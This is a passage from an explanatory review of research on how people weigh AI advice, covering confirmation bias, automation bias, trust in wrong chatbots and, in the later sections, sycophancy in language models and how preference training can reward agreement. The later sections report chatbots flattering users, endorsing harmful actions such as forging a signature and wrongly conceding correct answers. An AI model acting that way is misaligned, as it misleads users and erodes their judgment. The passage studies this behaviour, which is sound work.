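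The researchers had written a few sentences in favour of every possible diagnosis, and speech software read out whichever recommendation the experiment required, so no AI assessed the symptoms. Whatever a participant chose, the recommendation agreed with them in four cases and disagreed in the other four. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a human-like voice would influence people more than a mechanical one. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. It mattered a great deal, however, whether the advice agreed with them.

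| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before the advice | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Average confidence after the advice | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time to give the final answer | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The first row of the table is poor evidence for Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' conclusion that participants showed confirmation bias. We would expect the two columns to differ, because nobody has a reason to change a diagnosis that the AI has just endorsed. Participants also gave up their own answer in nearly half of the cases after a single contradiction, which does not suggest stubbornness. They may have been too willing to change, since the advice had no connection with the real cause of the symptoms. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that deference to the AI alone could explain the changes.

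Their main evidence for confirmation bias is that confidence rose by almost a full point after agreement but fell by less than a tenth of a point after disagreement. They argue that a person equally sensitive to both kinds of advice would lose about as much confidence as she gained. But the people who changed their minds were rating a different diagnosis the second time, which affects how much an unbiased person's confidence should change.

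Suppose a woman thinks diagnosis A is 50% likely and diagnoses B and C are each 25% likely. She believes the AI is right 70% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to name either of the two wrong diagnoses. Bayes' rule then gives the following.

| | AI names A | AI names B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this reply | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Her belief in A afterwards | 82% | 26% |
| Her belief in her final answer | 82% | 61% |

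If the AI names B, she should switch to B and be 61% sure of it, which is more than she was of A. Her confidence in her answer therefore rises whatever the AI replies, even though she is unbiased. Good advice helps people choose better answers, so on average they should be surer of the answer they end up with. The expected-belief test from the previous section applies to her belief in A, which passes because 0.425 × 0.824 + 0.575 × 0.261 = 0.50. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not ask people who switched how likely they still thought their first diagnosis was, so nobody can run the test on the full results.

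The results for the two groups fit this account fairly well. In the 148 cases where participants switched, their confidence rose by 0.24 points, while in the 176 cases where they kept their diagnosis against the AI's advice, it fell by 0.36 points. That fall is still much smaller than the 0.96-point rise after agreement, and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that the asymmetry remained when they looked only at cases where the diagnosis stayed the same. However, many people who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction probably thought little of the AI. They had less reason to lose confidence when it disagreed, and might also have gained less than others when it agreed. The experiment is therefore consistent with a confirmation bias in how people adjust their confidence, but it doesn't establish one.

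Earlier research on human advice makes such a bias more believable. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Andreas Kappes and others, in which people bet money on a judgment and could adjust the bet after seeing a partner's opinion. Agreement raised their bets more than disagreement lowered them. People also took the strength of the partner's opinion into account when it supported their own, but not when it contradicted them. This second result is harder to justify, because strong disagreement normally gives more reason for doubt than mild disagreement.

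This effect does not seem to require a special attitude to machines. In a 2022 study by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues, advice increased people's certainty more when it agreed with their first judgments. Once people decided to take the advice into account, they used it in much the same way whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from other people.

### How caseworkers explain disagreement

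*Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments on how people's expectations affect their response to an AI. When events went as people expected, they tended to dismiss an AI's contradictory suggestions, and often assumed that it was malfunctioning. That assumption can be as sensible as deciding that a thermometer is broken when it gives an unexpected reading. When something unexpected had happened, people instead concentrated on making sense of the situation.

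Such experiments use invented cases, and participants know that nobody will suffer if they are wrong. Child welfare caseworkers' decisions have serious consequences, because they judge whether the government should intervene in a family. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, who had access to an algorithm's risk scores. The researchers read verbatim transcripts of the caseworkers' discussions to see how they talked about the algorithm at work.

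Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. This is reasonable if the scores are informative. A family with a middling score is about as likely to be in trouble as the average family that caseworkers discuss, so the score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change their judgment. A very high or very low score is stronger evidence.

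When a score differed from their own view, caseworkers explained why the algorithm was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history and to particular risk factors, and lacked information about the family's circumstances. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. Eiermann and colleagues nevertheless found no principled resistance to algorithmic tools. They think the caseworkers' responses help explain why such tools may have only a modest effect on what officials do.

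The caseworkers' criticisms may well be correct. Past records won't show an algorithm that a violent partner moved out last week, but a caseworker who has spoken to the family might know. The same criticisms apply when the score agrees with the caseworker, because the algorithm is missing the same kind of information. Whether the caseworkers were biased therefore depends on whether they also discounted scores that supported them. If they objected only to unwelcome scores, they were doing what the students in the death-penalty experiment did when they found fault mainly with the study that contradicted their view. The answer also depends on how the children fared when caseworkers overruled the algorithm, since good local knowledge should lead to better decisions than the score alone.

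## When do people follow an AI that is wrong?

The caseworkers in Douglas County rarely changed a decision to match an algorithm's score, but in other settings people have followed a computer even when better evidence contradicted it. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students doing a simulated flight task had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it more often than students who had no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, many took it although the gauges showed otherwise. Both errors are examples of automation bias.

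People can also trust computers too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between betting on an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People adjusted their estimates more when they thought the same advice came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail.

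The advice in these experiments was usually a number or a brief instruction. A chatbot can also explain its answer and reply to objections, which might expose its mistakes or make them more convincing.

### When the chatbot gives the tempting answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone, and the others could consult a GPT-4o chatbot inside the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. Participants could ask it as much as they liked and submit any answer.

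Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they submitted the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

The second figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that comes to mind first, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already thought of "ten cents" when they opened the chat and read the same answer counts as having followed the AI. Shaw and Nave did not record people's first answers, so they could not separate these people from those who changed their minds.

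Accuracy is a better guide, because chance decided who had a chatbot and when it was wrong.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Access to a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. That average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so its answer could not have affected them. They opened it on 52.8% of these puzzles, so the loss when they did must have been about 27 points (14.3/0.528). The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points when people consulted a chatbot that was right. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, which was still better than working alone.

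Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they infer surrender from the answer a participant gives, so their measure does not distinguish someone who worked through the explanation and wrongly found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without reading it. Participants also had no particular reason to expect that the chatbot had hidden instructions to mislead them. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible.

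People who used the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Their confidence did not fall noticeably when the chatbot was wrong more often. People who trusted AI more in general were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

In another experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20% among those who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. But they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.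 Participants received either both money and feedback or neither, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

Shaw and Nave separately tested a 30-second time limit. It made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

### Fewer people admit that they don't know

Shaw and Nave's participants tried to solve each puzzle, but in everyday life people can also decide that they don't know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that decision in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used,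 StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. About one in ten requests to the AI failed because of technical problems, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers the model had given earlier. This time, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%.

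Later experiments also measured accuracy. When participants were not paid for correct answers, those without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with it answered 9.2% correctly. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows results from an experiment with 843 people in which every question came with a reminder of these payments.

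| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When no money depended on their answers, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. Thirty of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other 17 from people who would have been right. When money was at stake, people asked for the AI's advice less often and did somewhat better, but those with access still lost about 36 cents on average over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

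Capraro told IBM Think, a company news site, that participants seemed to be outsourcing their judgment instead of weighing a second opinion. The researchers argue in the paper that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, since the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that. If someone has no idea what colour the turtle is and thinks an AI is usually right about films, she learns something when it names a colour. If she now thinks the answer is probably correct, she would be wrong to keep saying "I don't know".

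In an experiment with 812 people, Marcoccia and colleagues found that average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. When people could win or lose money, it was 38 without the AI and 74 with it. The researchers suggest that having a fluent answer available makes people willing to answer with less confidence, though they acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism. Their data fit a simpler explanation. With money at stake, anyone more than 50% sure should answer, so people with the AI may have used the same threshold as everyone else and felt sure enough to pass it. Their mistake would then be believing the AI about an obscure detail, rather than forgetting that they could decline to answer.

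Advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in some search engines, and the share of questions that unpaid participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

These experiments show how people respond to wrong AI answers, but not how often people will encounter them. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one, about a character's vehicle, but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has tested whether people would decline as rarely if the AI were usually right. If it were, declining less would often be an improvement.

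### Does experience correct trust?

A person who asks one AI many questions might learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

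In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's first answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

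The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, they had felt very unsure about this question. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong.

| Participant's first answer | Adviser's record on the first four questions | Followed, with feedback | Followed, without feedback |
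|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Sure and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

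Feedback taught people which advisers to trust, but it also made them more likely to follow a trusted adviser's mistake. In the fourth row, 67% of people gave up a correct answer when an AI that had been right four times was wrong. Without feedback, only 38% followed the same kind of adviser.

We can estimate how much someone should learn from four results. Suppose she starts out thinking the adviser's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the adviser then gets n out of four answers right, she should expect it to get the next one right with probability (n + 1)/6. After four right answers, that probability is 5/6, so its next piece of advice has a likelihood ratio of 5. After four wrong answers, it is 1/6, so the ratio is 1/5 and the advice is evidence for the opposite answer. If she is 60% sure of her answer and an adviser that got all four wrong disagrees, she should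 become 88% sure.

Sixty-one percent of unsure participants switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong every time, yet they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. Their reliance remained high even though their trust had fallen. This may be partly because the conversation gave them arguments as well as a recommendation, and people can find an argument convincing without trusting whoever makes it.

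The people who abandoned a confident, correct answer had a better excuse. Two of the first four questions were always ones they had answered confidently and wrongly, so they learned from the feedback that their own confidence was unreliable, as well as how the adviser had performed. Across the experiments, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who realises that her confident answers are right only 55% of the time should be just 20% sure of one after an adviser with a likelihood ratio of 5 disagrees with it, so it is sensible for her to switch.

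The design also made learning without feedback unusually hard. On the first four questions, every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, however accurate it was. Jones and colleagues chose this balance so that participants could not judge an adviser's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. Outside the laboratory, if a person is right about 80% of the things she feels sure of, an AI that is always wrong would contradict her on 80% of them. The results may therefore understate what people can learn without feedback.

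Participants could judge the adviser's answers by its arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers and 48% of the false answers that the adviser argued for against their own view. They noticed something wrong with many of the false arguments, but trusted the adviser just as much on the last question. Similarly, Bregolin and colleagues' participants failed to use their knowledge of the coloured balls to judge the robot that advised them.

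Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls only when feedback reveals mistakes. Most of their results support this, since people usually followed the chatbot from the first conversation. But when people were sure of their own answer, reliance rose from 38% to 67%, which suggests that confirmed successes can also increase it.

Participants earned nothing for accuracy, which may have made them more willing to give in. They also had only five conversations, all in one session, with a model instructed to persuade them. An AI that is wrong by accident might argue less persuasively, and people might learn more from months of use.

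### How much protection does confidence give?

In all four experiments, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the adviser's record could not explain the result, and estimated how often an AI would change people's minds:

| Confidence in first answer | First answer was right | First answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
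| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

When people were moderately confident in their answer, the AI was equally persuasive whether it argued for a falsehood or the truth. Among highly confident people, those who were right resisted the AI much more than those who were wrong, probably because they knew enough to find the flaw in a false argument.

This protection applies to few of the questions people would ask a chatbot. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and people generally ask about things they are unsure of. Confidence also did little to stop people with wrong answers from accepting the right ones, which is encouraging for the use of AI to correct mistakes.

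### Would people follow a human as readily?

Jones and colleagues' last experiment compared GPT-5, released in August 2025, with human advisers recruited online. The researchers assigned each adviser, human or AI, an answer to argue for. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback. They were told only that their partner was "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as an AI.

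Across all conversations, people ended up with an AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. On the last question, people followed the AI more often if it had a good record. They followed it 90% of the time if it had been right every time, and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

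This does not show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. Logg and colleagues could test that because they gave everyone the same advice under different labels. Here the advice differed. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the subject. Even when they had the right answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant might reasonably doubt such an adviser despite a good record, because the researchers had supplied the answers behind that record. Expert human advisers might have done much better.

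Human advisers were also less persuasive than the AI when they were wrong. On the last question, they persuaded people of 65% of true answers and 33% of false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The AI's 15-point gap between true and false answers was not statistically reliable. The experiment could not establish that the gap was larger for humans, but it raises the possibility that skilled persuaders lose less of their influence when they argue for a false answer.

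### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

People now use the same AI for unrelated tasks, so they may apply what they learned about it in one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* with 240 people who checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images. The researchers wrote the AI's outputs in advance to fix its accuracy within each task and vary it between tasks. Participants reported how accurate they thought the AI was and decided each time whether to accept its output or act on their own.

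People's expectations of the AI at the start of a task depended on how accurate they believed it was after the previous one. For every 10 percentage points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they began the next task expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. If good grammar corrections raise a student's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 70% to 90%, she might expect its travel plans to be 6 to 8 points more accurate before seeing any of them.

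Biswas and colleagues say that a rational person would reset her beliefs for each task, which seems too strict. Models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, so success in one task is some evidence about another. Whether people carried over too much from one task to the next depends on how closely an AI's accuracy on the two is related, which will differ between systems. Some of the link between people's ratings on the two tasks may also come from personality, because people who are optimistic about AI would rate it highly on both.

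Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have. Biswas and colleagues calculated the correct change by treating a prior belief as an imaginary record of past answers. Suppose a woman expects an AI to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. If it then gets four of the next ten right, her combined record is 11 out of 20, so her belief should fall to 55%. If she moved only half as far, she would still expect 62.5%. A high expectation carried over from another task would therefore persist through several mistakes, even when people recognize them.

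These beliefs mattered, because they were the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's output.

### Deferring to an AI while preferring one that agrees

These results are compatible with the finding that police officers and psychologists trusted an AI more when it matched their own judgment, because a person can prefer advice that agrees with them and still defer to advice that doesn't. The studies of officers and psychologists compared responses to those two kinds of advice, while the chatbot studies measured how often people followed wrong advice.

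In the earlier example, a judge chooses between two cities with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the AI disagrees with her, she should switch to its answer if she was 70% sure of her own, but keep her own if she was 90% sure. In both cases, she should trust the AI's answer more when it agrees with her. If she was 70% sure, she should think its answer 90% likely to be right when it agrees and 63% likely when it disagrees. If she was 90% sure, the figures are 97% and 31%. An observer might call her gullible when she switches and stubborn when she doesn't, even though she assumes in both cases that the AI is right 80% of the time.

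The firmness of people's first beliefs could therefore explain much of the difference between studies. Police officers had years of experience with robberies, while few people remember the colour of a cartoon turtle. Results within Jones and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, but the researchers did not assign people's confidence at random, so other differences between easy and hard questions may have contributed. The evidence from Biswas and colleagues is unclear because they report in their abstract that self-confidence reduced reliance on the AI even when beliefs about it were held constant, but say in their introduction that it did not.

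Expertise may matter for the same reason. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate. In the first three of Jones and colleagues' experiments, however, students who rated their own knowledge of a subject more highly gave more accurate first answers but did not resist wrong advice any better. Few of the students claimed advanced knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about real experts. People who enjoy effortful thinking did resist somewhat better. It remains a conjecture that expertise made the police officers and psychologists more selective, because no experiment described here gave professionals and novices the same chatbot advice on a professional question.

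People may also defer less if they have already committed to an answer, though commitment alone can't be much protection. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with older research on human advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way toward the adviser's answer. People in that research usually answered before they received advice, whereas participants in the film and puzzle experiments could consult the AI before writing anything down. But Jones and colleagues' participants had all committed to an answer, and without feedback about 89% of the unsure ones still abandoned it. None of these experiments properly tested the effect of commitment by asking a random half of the participants for a first answer.

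Another plausible difference is whether people want one answer to be true, but these studies didn't test it. People have little reason to hope that a turtle is green, but a liberal may want an AI to be wrong when it accuses a judge of bias against polluters. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for correct answers, which gave them a reason to be accurate but no reason to prefer a particular answer. Jones and colleagues doubt that their own findings would extend to political or ethical views that matter to people's identity. To test the effect of wanting an answer to be true, researchers would have to make the same AI advice welcome to some people and unwelcome to others.

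The best direct evidence is about the form of the advice. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people either to have a conversation with the adviser or to read a one-line message giving the adviser's answer. People gave up a confident, correct answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after the message. The police officers received little more than such a message, so they may have found it easier to disagree than they would have with a chatbot that could argue back. The experiment does not show which part of a conversation persuades people. The AI was more likely to persuade participants when its opening message flattered them, but flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

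## What happens when an AI tends to agree with its user?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided when an AI would agree with people or contradict them. The chatbots people use at home have their own tendencies, including sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user regardless of the merits. Agreeing with a user who is right is not in itself sycophantic.

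### How training can reward agreement

Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it to give answers that people like, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If raters favour answers that match the user's views, the language model can learn to give such answers.

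*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided early evidence that AI assistants tend to agree with their users. The study tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

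Sharma and colleagues tested whether human raters favour answers that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of those choices, although raters also favoured truthful answers. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points.

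The researchers generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but the answers were even less sycophantic when they prompted the preference model to favour truth. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic before then, so earlier training probably contributed.

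Raters may also reward sycophancy because they can't tell that an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's misconception with two replies, one that agreed persuasively and one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not look anything up. They were also judging replies to someone else, so they had less reason than the user to want agreement.

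*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. An AI grader judged how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The "gap" below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

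| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the more agreeable answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred the less agreeable answer | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Gap, correct factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Gap, mistaken claims about morals or relationships | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters leaned only slightly toward agreement overall, and often did so when the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter them. But the gap for mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena is large. Its voters are real users of an open website, while the other two collections come from recruited raters. The voters may therefore have cared more about hearing that they had behaved well. The collections also differ in other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train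 models on them to test the ratings' effect.

Developers also use AI models to grade answers, and a grader's instructions can accidentally reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for "social harmony", the criteria favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using criteria for 20 such values. The resulting models agreed without justification 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained using criteria that favoured the opposite values. The 20 values were chosen because they were likely to show this effect. Among values picked at random, some increased unwarranted agreement and others reduced it.

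Telling a model about its user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, a one-paragraph profile of the user raised unwarranted agreement by an average of seven percentage points. Without the profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 48%, depending on the model. The researchers wrote the users' messages to invite agreement, so these rates don't describe everyday use. On average, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Models may therefore be less likely to correct the people who are least willing to reconsider a belief.

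### Advice about personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved well, a question with no standard answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human replies with those of 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

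On general requests for advice, the gap between models and humans was 48%. Humans affirmed the user 39% of the time, so the models' rate was 87% if the gap is in percentage points, as the paper's chart suggests, or 58% if it is relative. These rates leave out replies that took no clear side, which were most of a typical model's replies. The human replies came from professional advice columnists and popular Reddit answers, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). These advisers may be blunter than a friend would be.

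Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. A model that guessed at random would side with the writer about half the time, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models were flattering writers or judging poorly. The models also endorsed 47% of deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

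The researchers then tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum, then read an AI-written reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers modified the chatbot to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

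Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
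| Imagined dilemma, with the reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. As an earlier section explained, people can reasonably trust a source more for agreeing with them, but only if it was free to disagree. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they apparently assumed it was free to disagree.

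Neither a warm, human-like tone nor knowing that a reply came from an AI made a noticeable difference to how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted identical replies less, and rated their quality lower, when the replies were labelled as AI rather than human, but sycophantic replies changed people's judgments just as much under either label.

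The researchers instructed the comparison AI to be critical, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure they were in the right, rather than from sycophancy making them more sure. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition to separate these effects, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had good reasons not to apologise.

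The main outcomes were also ratings that people gave straight after one conversation, and people don't always do what they intend. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter to the other person in the conflict. After disapproving replies, 75% of letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic replies. The difference is large, but writing a letter for researchers is easier than apologising to someone.

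### Flattery or one-sided facts?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. As Hedrih describes, the first experiment used GPT-4o and covered gun control. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third compared GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate participants' views and others to challenge them. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

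People who talked to the validating chatbots became more extreme in their opinions, by 2.7 percentage points, and more certain of them, by 4.0 points (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). They also became more likely to rate themselves above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. Chatbots that challenged people reduced both certainty and extremity, the latter by 2.3 points compared with the control group. People considered these chatbots highly biased but still moderated their views after talking to them, just as Cheng and colleagues' participants followed an AI that they trusted less.

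GPT-4o without special instructions did not make participants' views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The clear effects came from chatbots told to agree or disagree, so they are evidence of what sycophancy can do to opinions, not of what ordinary GPT-4o was doing in 2025. The shifts were also small and followed brief conversations, and the experiments don't show whether they would fade within days or build up over months of use.

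In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts and others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people who heard agreement ended up more extreme than people who heard disagreement. This difference did not appear when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. If this is right, the main danger to beliefs is the evidence a sycophantic chatbot selects, and removing its compliments would leave most of that danger.

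### How much is an agreeing reply worth?

Suppose a woman is 60% sure of a claim, which is odds of 3 to 2. She asks a chatbot about it three times, and it agrees each time. If she treats each reply as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, her odds become 1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 40.5, and she ends up 98% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, each reply has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should still be 60% sure.

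Many chatbots probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a chatbot agrees automatically in a fraction s of its replies, and otherwise gives an honest answer that is right 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is then

(s + 0.75(1 − s)) / (s + 0.25(1 − s))

| Share of replies that agree automatically | Likelihood ratio of one agreeing reply | Correct belief after three |
|---|---|---|
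| None | 3 | 98% |
| Half | 1.4 | 80% |
| Nine in ten | 1.05 | 64% |
| All | 1 | 60% |

Even the first row is optimistic, because a real chatbot that makes a mistake once is likely to repeat it when the user asks again.

This chatbot contradicts the user only when it answers honestly, so its disagreement keeps a likelihood ratio of 1/3 no matter how often it flatters her, as long as it does not always agree. Someone who knows that her chatbot tends to agree should therefore discount its approval but take its objections seriously.

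### Becoming certain without learning

Chatbots also supply examples and facts, and a sycophantic one may choose ones that fit what the user has just said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but doesn't know the chatbot selects its examples this way. She tells the chatbot her hypothesis, and it replies with an example drawn as if that hypothesis were true. She treats the example as a fair sample of the world, updates her belief, and states a hypothesis again.

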